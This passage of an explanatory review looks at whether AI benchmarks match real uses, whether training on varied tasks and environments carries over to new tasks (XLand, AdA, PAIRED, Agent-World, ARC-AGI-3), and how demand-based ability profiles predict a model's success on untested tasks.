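where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of topic $i$ in the two collections. The result is 1 if both have the same mix of topics and 0 if they have no topic in common. The three collections of users' questions had similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another, despite their different origins.

The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users, and the benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the shift to new energy sources. About 60% of its questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. The expected answers were mostly values, brief statements or multiple-choice answers, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists. The differences in purpose and form remained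 when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so the choice of topics doesn't explain them.

This is only one benchmark, which language models generated from textbooks to test graduate-level climate science. Such a test can reasonably leave out home insulation grants. The mismatch matters when someone uses the score as evidence that an assistant gives good advice about climate change in general.

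Testers can't easily use users' questions because these are often open-ended and depend on context, which makes it hard to supply reference answers. Liu and colleagues suggest a partial solution. They found that people ask AI systems much the same things they ask other people on Reddit, and that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cover a similar mix of topics. A benchmark builder could use those reports to answer the kinds of question people ask.

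### Looking for untested concepts inside a model

All the comparisons so far start from categories of tasks or questions. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its categories from inside a language model. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which are hard to interpret because each number usually contributes to many ideas.

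A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary so that a few entries at a time can accurately rebuild the original numbers. Many entries are active only on text about one recognisable topic, such as English football. Another language model can label each entry by examining the text that activates it. Researchers call these entries concepts.

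To find out how well a benchmark covers a concept, Bohacek and colleagues run each test question through the model and record how strongly the concept is active. They average this over the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. If $s_{c,i}$ is the result for concept $c$ on question $i$, the coverage of that concept in benchmark $b$ is

$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in D_b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c' \in C}\sum_{i \in D_b} s_{c',i}}$$

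where $D_b$ is the set of questions in the benchmark and $C$ is the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary had only three concepts, with total activations of 6, 3 and 0. The average is 3, so their coverage scores would be 2, 1 and 0. Bohacek and colleagues average each concept's scores over a group of benchmarks and call the concept missing if the result is practically zero.

They also estimate how well the model performs on each concept by weighting its result on each question by the concept's activation. If a concept is active at 0.8 on a question the model gets right and at 0.2 on one it gets wrong, the model's score for that concept is 0.8.

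They applied this to ten benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Most concepts had low coverage, a few had very high coverage, and 314, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing. These included regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. The second is important for a question about ibuprofen, where a careful assistant might ask about the user's other conditions. However, the formula measures activity on the test questions, not the model's answers, so concepts that describe an assistant's behaviour may be missing partly because they would appear only in a reply.

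Compilation and computer security were among the least represented concepts in SWE-bench. This result is easier to verify, because the benchmark draws on twelve software projects and none of them is a compiler or a security tool.

Although only 1% of concepts are missing, this doesn't mean that the benchmarks cover 99% of what people need. Some concepts, such as one that marks the start of a new conversation, have nothing to do with uses, and even very slight activity keeps a concept off the missing list. The method also can't find a gap that the model has no concept for, so it would miss a use that is entirely new to the model. A different model's dictionary gave similar themes but divided them differently. A model may also perform poorly on a concept because the concept appears mainly in difficult questions.

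### Searching the tests for a particular use

Someone with a specific use in mind can search existing tests for it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description in ordinary language, such as "write a function in Go". A language model turns the description into three sample test questions. The tool then finds the most similar examples in a collection of about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a language model removes clearly off-topic ones.

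They used the tool to compare variants of the same ability. When they searched for tests of writing functions in different programming languages, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 48% for Rust, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. In creative writing, the figure was 76% for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction. These percentages describe the search results, not the whole collection, but the tool looks for the closest matches, so a low figure suggests that few good matches exist. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of ability in Go.

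The tool found relevant tests more easily for subjects (89% of results) and broad skills (84%) than for concrete applications (56%), such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suggest that relevant examples of these applications are scarce. If so, the tests are weakest at the level of detail people use in their requests.

Ten practitioners checked the relevance of results for 71 uses. On average they agreed fairly well with the language model for most types of search, but in one group they rated relevance at 0.58, compared with the model's 0.88. They also often disagreed with one another about whether a result was fully or partly relevant, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

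Even a relevant test doesn't settle how well a system performs, because tests of the same subject can rank systems differently. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on established benchmarks and then on related examples that the tool had found. They allowed for the noise of small samples by drawing equally small subsets of each benchmark. Some rankings stayed similar and others were partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages of text. For puzzle-solving, one set of questions included a logic problem about coloured objects on a desk, and the other included a request for help from someone who had never done a crossword.

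### Must tests resemble use?

A test can be informative even if it doesn't resemble ordinary use. If every system that can repair unfamiliar software could also draft a sound contract, a coding score would predict how well a system drafts contracts, and the shortage of legal examples would matter little. Wang and colleagues note that software can do work in many fields, so better programming may help with other jobs too, but they think general programming tests miss much that is specific to those fields.

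Random samples often miss rare dangers, so a tester may also reasonably include hundreds of questions about drug interactions, even if such questions are a tiny share of use.

The tester can correct for this when estimating average performance, by reweighting the categories much as a developer can reweight training emails. Suppose programming makes up 90% of a test and advice the other 10%, and a system scores 0.9 on programming and 0.5 on advice. Its overall score is 0.86. If programming makes up 4.2% of real use, as it did in OpenAI's study, and advice is taken to represent everything else, the estimate becomes

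$$0.042 \times 0.9 + 0.958 \times 0.5 \approx 0.52$$

A tester could likewise give more weight to the few legal examples in the agent benchmarks, but the result would then depend heavily on those few cases.

Reweighting can't help with a category that has no examples, so any conclusion about that category depends on the argument that abilities transfer. That argument is plausible for general abilities such as following instructions or noticing a contradiction. However, the conflicting rankings for Hinduism, which come from only eight models, suggest that transfer can fail even between two tests of the same subject. The argument is much less plausible for local facts. The Australians in WildChat often asked about their own country's laws, regulators and public services. An assistant may reason about a visa application as carefully as it reasons about code, but it also needs accurate information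 about the current Australian visa rules.

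## Does training on more varied tasks make a system work on new ones?

Training on more varied tasks usually helps a system with new tasks that share a format or a set of rules with the training tasks. The gains shrink on less similar tasks, and in some experiments performance has fallen. It matters how different the new tasks in each experiment were, because developers would have less need to list a system's uses if varied training prepared it for any task.

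### Billions of tasks in one simulated world

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward. By 2020 it had produced agents that beat top professionals at complex games, but each could usually play only the game it had trained on. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's attempt to train an agent that could play games it had not trained on. The team built XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, floors and coloured objects in which a computer can generate new tasks. A task combines a layout, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are built from a few relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker earns reward while it can see the hider, and the hider while it is out of sight.

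After training on about 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward on every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, though earning some reward is a low bar. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than the best for any one task. For instance, it often experimented until it reached a rewarding state. About 30 more minutes of training on a single new task could greatly improve its score, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

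Players in XLand had the same controls and the same kind of view in every task, and objects obeyed similar physics. Capture the flag was new to the agent, but its goal of putting two cubes on a floor of a certain colour used the same relations as the training games.

A later DeepMind agent, AdA, had to cope with changes in the rules as well. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that made some objects vanish and others appear. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn into a purple cube. When these rules were hidden, the agent had to discover them by experiment. It got several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world was reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory. Its network did not change during the test, so it had to hold anything it learned about the new task in memory.

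The new version of XLand allowed more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and AdA's training drew on a pool of 25 billion. The pool therefore covered at most

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{10}}{10^{40}} = 2.5 \times 10^{-30}$$

of the space by count. Even so, extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the people reported lag that may have lowered their scores. Coverage by count is evidently a poor guide to performance when tasks share so much structure.

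The team also compared the full pool with one of 200 million tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool did better, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest, and the bigger of two networks benefited more. But these test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result shows that a larger sample helps with other tasks from the same source. The handwritten tasks are a harder test. AdA failed one that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

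AdA's performance levelled off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the network. More training in the same task space would therefore probably have added little.

### Many tasks in words

Language models changed in a similar way when developers began to train them on collections of tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google trained a model with 137 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. To test whether the training carried over to new tasks, they held out whole types of task, so that a model tested on translation, for instance, had been trained without any translation datasets. The model did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw any worked examples.

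Training on more types of task improved results on the held-out types. But models with 8 billion parameters or fewer became worse at the held-out tasks after the same training, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. As with AdA, larger models gained more from variety. This method, called instruction tuning, has since become a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant.

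### Choosing training tasks by regret

A large supply of tasks helps little if most are too easy or too hard to learn from. Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed, and AdA learned far less from tasks sampled uniformly than from selected ones. One influential method selects tasks by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score.

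*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with mazes. A developer leaves some settings of the environment open, such as the positions of the walls. Choosing these settings at random scatters the walls and seldom produces anything like a maze. A generator that earns reward whenever the learner fails will wall off the goal, which teaches the learner nothing. Rewarding the generator for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score, avoids this, but nobody knows the best achievable score in a new maze. Dennis and colleagues therefore substitute the score of a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, repeats four steps.

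1. The generator chooses the settings and so creates a maze.
2. The learner and the second agent each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. Training adjusts the generator and the second agent to increase the regret, and the learner to reduce it.

With some made-up scores, the effect is as follows.

| Maze | Learner's average | Second agent's best | Estimated regret |
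|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator gets the most reward for corridors, which are difficult but possible. Once the learner has mastered them, they stop producing regret, so the generator has to find something harder. This raises the difficulty without anyone planning the lessons.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a learner that minimises its largest regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some learner can do this and that successes score far enough above failures. Suppose every success scores between 0.8 and 1, and every failure between 0 and 0.1. A learner that succeeds in every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.2. A learner that fails in even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there, because a score of at least 0.8 was possible and it scored at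 most 0.1. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out the second learner.

This guarantee applies to the ideal solution, which real training may not reach. The second agent's score may also be a poor estimate of the best achievable score. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator gets no reward for producing that maze again. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the settings that the developer lets the generator change. A generator that can only move walls will never make a maze with a locked door.

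AdA's training used a simpler version without a second agent. The program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, trained the agent on them, and regularly tested random new tasks for inclusion. The archived tasks gradually became more complex, although the procedure did not explicitly select for complexity. This method outperformed uniform sampling and a simpler filter that removed unsuitable tasks. Its lead over the filter was largest when the agent had many trials to adapt.

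### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

Researchers who train language models to use software now mean different things by "scaling environments". *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates three practices by what each adds to training. Developers could use any of them to train a travel assistant.

| What grows | What stays the same | Example |
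|---|---|---|
| Trajectories, or records of attempts | Tasks and rules | More attempts at booking a return flight on one website |
| Tasks | Rules | Group bookings and trips with several stops on that website |
| Environments | Neither | Other websites, with different tools, error messages and refund procedures |

By these definitions, the 2021 version of XLand mostly varied the tasks, since its games differed largely in their goals and starting layouts. AdA's object-changing rules varied the environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that only new environments prepare an agent for changes in the rules themselves. For example, an assistant that has made a million bookings on one website may still fail on another. Theirs is a position paper, so the claim needs to be tested in experiments that separate the effect of new environments from that of new tasks.

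They also propose a way to check whether two environments really differ. Imagine that an agent acts in each environment for $H$ steps, and let $z_{1:H}$ be the record of its actions and everything it observes. The distance between environments $E$ and $E'$ is

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and $\Pi$ is a set of ways of acting. The formula takes the way of acting that reveals the largest difference. If two booking sites run on different code but always respond identically, their distance is zero, and practising on both adds no variety.

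A large difference between tasks may still be unimportant. Renaming every button on a website changes what the agent observes at each step, while a small change to the refund rules might be visible only after a cancellation but could easily do more harm. Developers have few established ways to measure useful variety. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that methods for checking whether a training environment works correctly are well established, but that how to evaluate diversity remains under-researched. The number of environments is therefore only a rough indication of how varied they are.

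### From no environments to 1,978

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built 1,978 environments, the most of any of these experiments. Each consists of a database and tools for reading or changing it. The environments have 19,822 tools in all. Their themes came from product documents, descriptions of existing tools, and specifications of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. AI agents collected data from the web and wrote the tools. Other programs then composed tasks, and the researchers kept only those that a test agent completed in at least two of five attempts.

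To measure the effect of variety, they trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments. They tested each model on four domains from existing benchmarks: databases, web searches, requests that take several turns, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, and the gains were smaller after that.

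Web search accounts for half of this improvement. Its score rose from 7% to 47%, which adds 10 points to an average over four domains. The other three rose by an average of about 13.5 points. The database test appears to be very small. Most of its published scores are close to multiples of 1/21, so when the score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%, the system may have solved about four tasks instead of one.

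The starting scores match those of Qwen3-8B, the open language model from which training began, so part of the total gain could come from practising tool use rather than from the variety of environments. Practice alone can't explain the jumps after 10 environments, unless the amount of training grew with the number of environments.

The test domains were also fairly close to the training environments. Dong and colleagues did not train specifically for the benchmarks, but the database test is from MCP-Mark, a suite built around MCP servers, and the training environments were partly derived from specifications for such servers. All four domains require much the same behaviour as the training tasks, which is to call tools, read the results and keep track of what has changed. The experiment supports the claim that more environments help with new databases and services of a familiar type.

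A wider set of results for the fully trained model is much less even.

| Test | Qwen3-8B (%) | Agent-World-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 7.0 | 47.0 |
| Customer service for a shop | 34.0 | 72.8 |
| Databases, on MCP-Mark | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| GitHub, on MCP-Mark | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Web browser control, on MCP-Mark | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Single-turn tool calls, not drawn from live use | 90.2 | 83.3 |

After training on nearly 2,000 environments, the model's score for browser control was unchanged, and its score on simple tool calls was about seven points lower. On ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's ARC that is quite unlike the training tasks, the model beat Qwen3-8B but scored only 6.5%. A larger version reached 8.5%.

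Dong and colleagues also used the model's failures to guide further training, much as regret guides the maze generator. They tested the larger model on new tasks in a selection of environments, had another AI agent diagnose its weaknesses, and generated extra tasks to address them. Its database score rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and to 38.1% after a second. The diagnosis could find only weaknesses that showed up in those environments, so it would have missed weaknesses in kinds of work that none of them contained.

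### Four kinds of coding exercise

Adding environments often adds training problems too, which makes it hard to tell whether variety or quantity produced the gain. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of problems fixed. They trained one copy of a Qwen3 model on 20,000 problems of a single type, which asked it to write a program from a description and some examples. Another copy trained on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other types:

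- predicting the output of a given program
- finding an input that would produce a given output
- finding an input that would make a program fail a test.

The copy with four types did better on two mathematics benchmarks, although neither copy had trained on mathematics. On new coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed with one attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The other copy became too specialised in easy questions and got worse at medium-difficulty ones, a problem the copy with four types avoided. A Llama model gave similar results when the researchers compared 20,000 problems of the four types with 25,000 real problems from coding contests.

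Quantity alone did much less. Increasing the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement.

This is better evidence for variety than a comparison in which the number of problems also grows. Still, the mixture may have helped either because it was varied or because one type of problem was especially useful. Predicting a program's output, for example, involves careful step-by-step calculation, which might help with mathematics even without the other types. The four types, which Sancaktar and colleagues call different environments, also all concern short programs with answers that a computer can check. They are much more alike than two websites with different tools and refund rules.

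In the same study, the researchers also tried to increase variety by adding 20,000 artificial coding problems to the 25,000 real ones, while keeping the total amount of training the same. Llama and a larger Qwen model improved in both coding and mathematics. The smaller Qwen model improved mainly in coding, and its mathematics scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

### When variety did not help

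Training on a wide range of tool tasks can make a model worse at other work. Dong and colleagues compared their model with EnvScaler-8B, which was also trained in automatically built tool environments. EnvScaler-8B did better than Qwen3-8B on several tests of tool use but worse on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and Terminal-Bench 1.0, which tests command-line work. Dong and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's environments may have done little to encourage the reasoning that software engineering needs.

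Training on varied tasks can also fail to prepare a system for new tasks, even when those tasks contain only familiar parts. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven small networks to turn one six-by-six board of digits into another using ten types of move, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{53}$ combinations of a starting board and a sequence of up to nine moves, and each network trained on 30 million examples.

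The largest network solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out set. It solved 55.3% of a second set, designed so that moves often cancelled or hid one another's effects, and 15.8% of its hardest third. The second set used no new types of move. Some of its sequences were longer than those in training, but the networks also did worse on sequences of familiar length.

Two variations help explain the drop. When Qi and colleagues limited how far the moves interfered with one another, performance returned to roughly the level of the ordinary test. It also recovered when they told the network every move except the last. The networks had learned what the moves did, but they were much less able to work out a sequence of moves whose effects interfered with one another. Similarly, a travel assistant could handle refunds and group bookings separately, yet fail when one member of a group cancels and the price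 changes for everyone else.

These networks were tiny by current standards and trained only on the puzzles, so their scores don't tell us how well an assistant would do. But the experiment shows that a network can do well on randomly held-out tasks and still have a weakness those tasks don't reveal, even after training on tens of millions of different examples. Size helped here too, with the largest network solving 15.8% of the hardest puzzles and the smallest 0.25%.

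### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, is the most prominent test of how systems cope with unfamiliar settings. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, as AdA did in XLand. But AdA had trained on tasks from the same generator as its test tasks, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be new to the systems that play them. People can solve all of the games.

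The ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models at launch, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), recorded a very rapid rise in scores.

| System | Month in 2026 | Score (%) |
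|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9 |

Scores rose within months of launch, so the launch scores did not mark a lasting limit on such systems. The scores don't show whether more varied training caused the rise. After March, developers knew what kind of games to expect and could create similar ones for practice, so even a game that was new to the system might have a general form its developers already knew.

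Both figures for GPT-6 Astra date from the same day, but they come from different harnesses, and the change of harness made a difference of 37 points. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages its record of what has happened so far. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats the 62.7% Astra scored with it as the figure for comparing models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text and other information the model can draw on at a given moment.

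One explanation is that the model could already work out the rules of most games but lost track of its discoveries under the Standard harness. Better context management would then help it keep track of them without supplying any part of the solution. The experiments with AdA make this plausible. AdA's network also stayed fixed while it learned a new game, and a longer memory improved its scores, particularly when it had several trials. A version with a simpler form of memory could not adapt.

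The other explanation is that the designers of the harness did some of the generalising. To write software that selects what to keep from a long game, they had to judge what would matter later. If that judgement suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well, some of the 99.9% reflects people's knowledge of the test, as the success of ANALOGY reflected what Evans knew about geometric puzzles. We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right. It would help to run the same harness, unchanged, on other kinds of long task that its designers had not considered. If the advantage remained, it would be more likely to come from a general aid to memory.

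In either case, the model and the harness produced the 99.9% together. A company that builds a travel assistant on GPT-6 Astra with its own software for storing past steps can't assume the assistant will learn an unfamiliar booking site equally well. The company would have to test the combination it plans to release.

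## Can results on tested tasks predict results on untested ones?

Results on tested tasks can predict results on untested ones to some extent, but the good evidence so far concerns questions with short answers that are easy to mark. The most developed method assumes that a system has a modest number of general abilities, and that every task demands some of them to some degree. If this is right, a developer could test the range of possible demands and then work out what each new request demands, instead of testing every use.

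This could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose there are 18 abilities and a task may demand each one at any of six levels, from 0 to 5, giving $6^{18}$ combinations, or about 100 trillion. If each ability limits success separately, the developer needs only $18 \times 5 = 90$ groups of test items, one for each level above 0 of each ability. This assumes that tasks share a particular structure. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, any claim to generality must make an assumption of this kind, and experiments can test this one.

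### Rating what a question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 scales for questions put to language models. Eleven describe general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five describe knowledge of broad areas, such as the natural sciences or applied fields like medicine and law. The other two record how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

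Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", which means 5 or above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level $l$, or about one in 100 at level 3. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels against people's actual results.

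In the study, GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. The average agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86, on an index where researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. All five had co-written the study, so outsiders with only the written descriptions might agree less.

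Because the ratings describe the question rather than an answer, a developer could in principle rate users' requests even without a reference answer.

### From test results to an ability profile

To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot how often a system succeeds at each level of demand for that ability. They leave out questions that demand more of something else. For example, a question at level 3 for natural science and level 4 for logic doesn't count towards the science curve, because a failure might be due to the logic. They then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates. The system's ability is the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

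Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, answered 62% of the 3,785 remaining natural science questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would push its score below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its estimated ability would stay the same. Unlike a benchmark score, ability is meant to describe the system independently of the mix of questions.

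Repeating this for every scale gives a profile of 18 numbers. Zhou and colleagues use such profiles to explain why one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored unevenly on four tests all supposed to measure reasoning.

| Test | Correct (%) | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5 | Little reasoning, typically level 2 or below |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8 | More reasoning than GSM8K |
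| GPQA | 59.1 | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3 | Reasoning at around level 4, sometimes 5 |

The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning, so GSM8K was well within its limits. Zhou and colleagues argue that a drop in quantitative ability to 3 would barely affect the model's GSM8K score, while a drop to 1 would affect it greatly. The model scored 90.5% on one reasoning test and 13.3% on another, and no one could have predicted the second score from the first alone.

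### Two requests to a travel assistant

A small example shows how a profile could predict success on a new request. Suppose a travel assistant has an ability of 4.5 in logical reasoning and 2.5 in applied knowledge. For each ability, the margin $m$ is the ability minus the demand. If only one ability matters, let the chance of success be

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

so that it is 50% when the ability equals the demand. One traveller wants to fit twelve museum visits around awkward opening hours. Another asks whether a medicine is legal in the country where they change planes.

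| Request | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Margins | Chance if margins average out | Chance if the smaller margin decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum visits | 4 | 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Medicine | 1 | 4 | 3.5 and −1.5 | 73% | 18% |

The assistant can't work out another country's drug laws by reasoning, so 18% is probably the better forecast for the medicine question. Assuming that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another would make the two requests look equally safe. To make a prediction, the developer therefore needs both an ability profile and knowledge of how the abilities combine, which may vary from one kind of task to another.

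### How accurate are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each system instead of choosing a rule for combining abilities. The training data are the demand ratings of the test questions and a record of which ones the system got right. The predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It estimates the system's chance of success on questions that were not used to train the predictor.

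They compared it with two predictors that work from the wording of the question. One averages word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other is a language model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned, or trained further, to predict success. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the full results for 15 language models.

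| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models. Each is the probability that the predictor rates success as more likely on a question the system got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, as would predicting the system's average score for every question.

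On known tasks, the predictor using demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, although training it took about 4 seconds per system instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. It had an advantage when the questions were less familiar. The predictor using word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned associations with particular topics that no longer held.

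The demand-based predictor's probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the embeddings and 12 for the fine-tuned model. The earlier version of the study reports comparable accuracy with only six of the scales, which supports the idea that most success depends on a few abilities, at least on these benchmarks.

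At a score of 0.747, the predictor still gets the order wrong for about one pair in four. The decline was steepest for models that reason at length before answering, which is a concern because the strongest systems now do this. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on known tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of very hard questions and to benchmarks whose demands overlap too little for a predictor trained on some of them to work well on the others. The second explanation is also a coverage problem, but it concerns the range of demands covered rather than the range of uses.

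The new benchmarks were also less new than an unforeseen use would be. All 20 came from nine papers, and three of them (MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA) test reasoning about the timing of events, so a held-out benchmark may have closely resembled others in the training data. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two automatic graders did not confidently agree. The results therefore show that demands can predict success on unfamiliar exam questions, but not whether they can predict how well a system will do a task like editing a cover letter.

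### Matching systems to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues extended the approach to the workplace in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They wrote their own 18 scales, which concentrate on basic abilities that employers take for granted in people but can't assume in an AI system. One example is object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated 19,535 test items on these scales. The researchers dropped two scales because the models disagreed so much about them, and merged the other 16 into eight because items that demanded one ability often demanded certain others too.

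They then surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job. Each employee chose the five activities most important to their work from a list of 18 that included checking and building rapport. For each activity, the employees imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its abilities, with the employees' points as weights. Suppose an activity gives 60% of the weight to language and 40% to planning. The average estimates for the six systems in the study were 4.02 and 1.99, which would give

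$$0.6 \times 4.02 + 0.4 \times 1.99 \approx 3.2$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable of the six systems for all 18 activities. The ranking hardly changed between activities, partly because employees gave most of the weight to nearly the same abilities each time.

The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demanded, so the scores do not give a probability of success. Planning might be equally important for arranging a team lunch and for evacuating a factory, and the two jobs would then get the same score, although the evacuation demands far more planning. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the scores only for choosing what to try out first. They did not check whether systems with higher scores did better at the work.

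### Can the abilities be recovered from the test?

The workplace study's test items leave some demands almost untested. No item reaches level 5 on any of the eight combined scales. Every item requires some language ability, but 97% require only level 1 or 2. When nearly all the items need about the same small amount of language ability, it is hard to tell how much more a system has, or whether a failure came from language or something else.

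Prunty and colleagues checked whether their method could still find the right answers. They created 20 simulated agents with known abilities, generated their results on the test items, and tried to work back from the results to the abilities. The model behind these calculations combines the margins $m_k$ of the $K$ abilities that an item demands as follows:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

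The chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. When $\tau$ is close to 0, this chance depends on the average margin, and as $\tau$ grows, it depends increasingly on the smallest one. With $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the travel assistant would have a 71% chance of success with the museum visits and a 31% chance with the medicine.

When the margins averaged out, the correlation between the true and estimated values was only 0.67 for language and 0.61 for integrating information. With $\tau = 1$, these rose to 0.90 and 0.83, and the correlations for all eight abilities averaged 0.84, with a low of 0.76. The lack of demanding language items therefore reduced the correlations less than one might expect.

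Estimating a system's overall level was harder. If every ability rises by one and $\alpha$ falls by one, the predictions stay the same, so the data can't separate the two. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate $\alpha$ for each agent, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12. It was 0.98 when they assumed that all the agents shared one $\alpha$, which was true of the simulated agents but may not be true of real systems.

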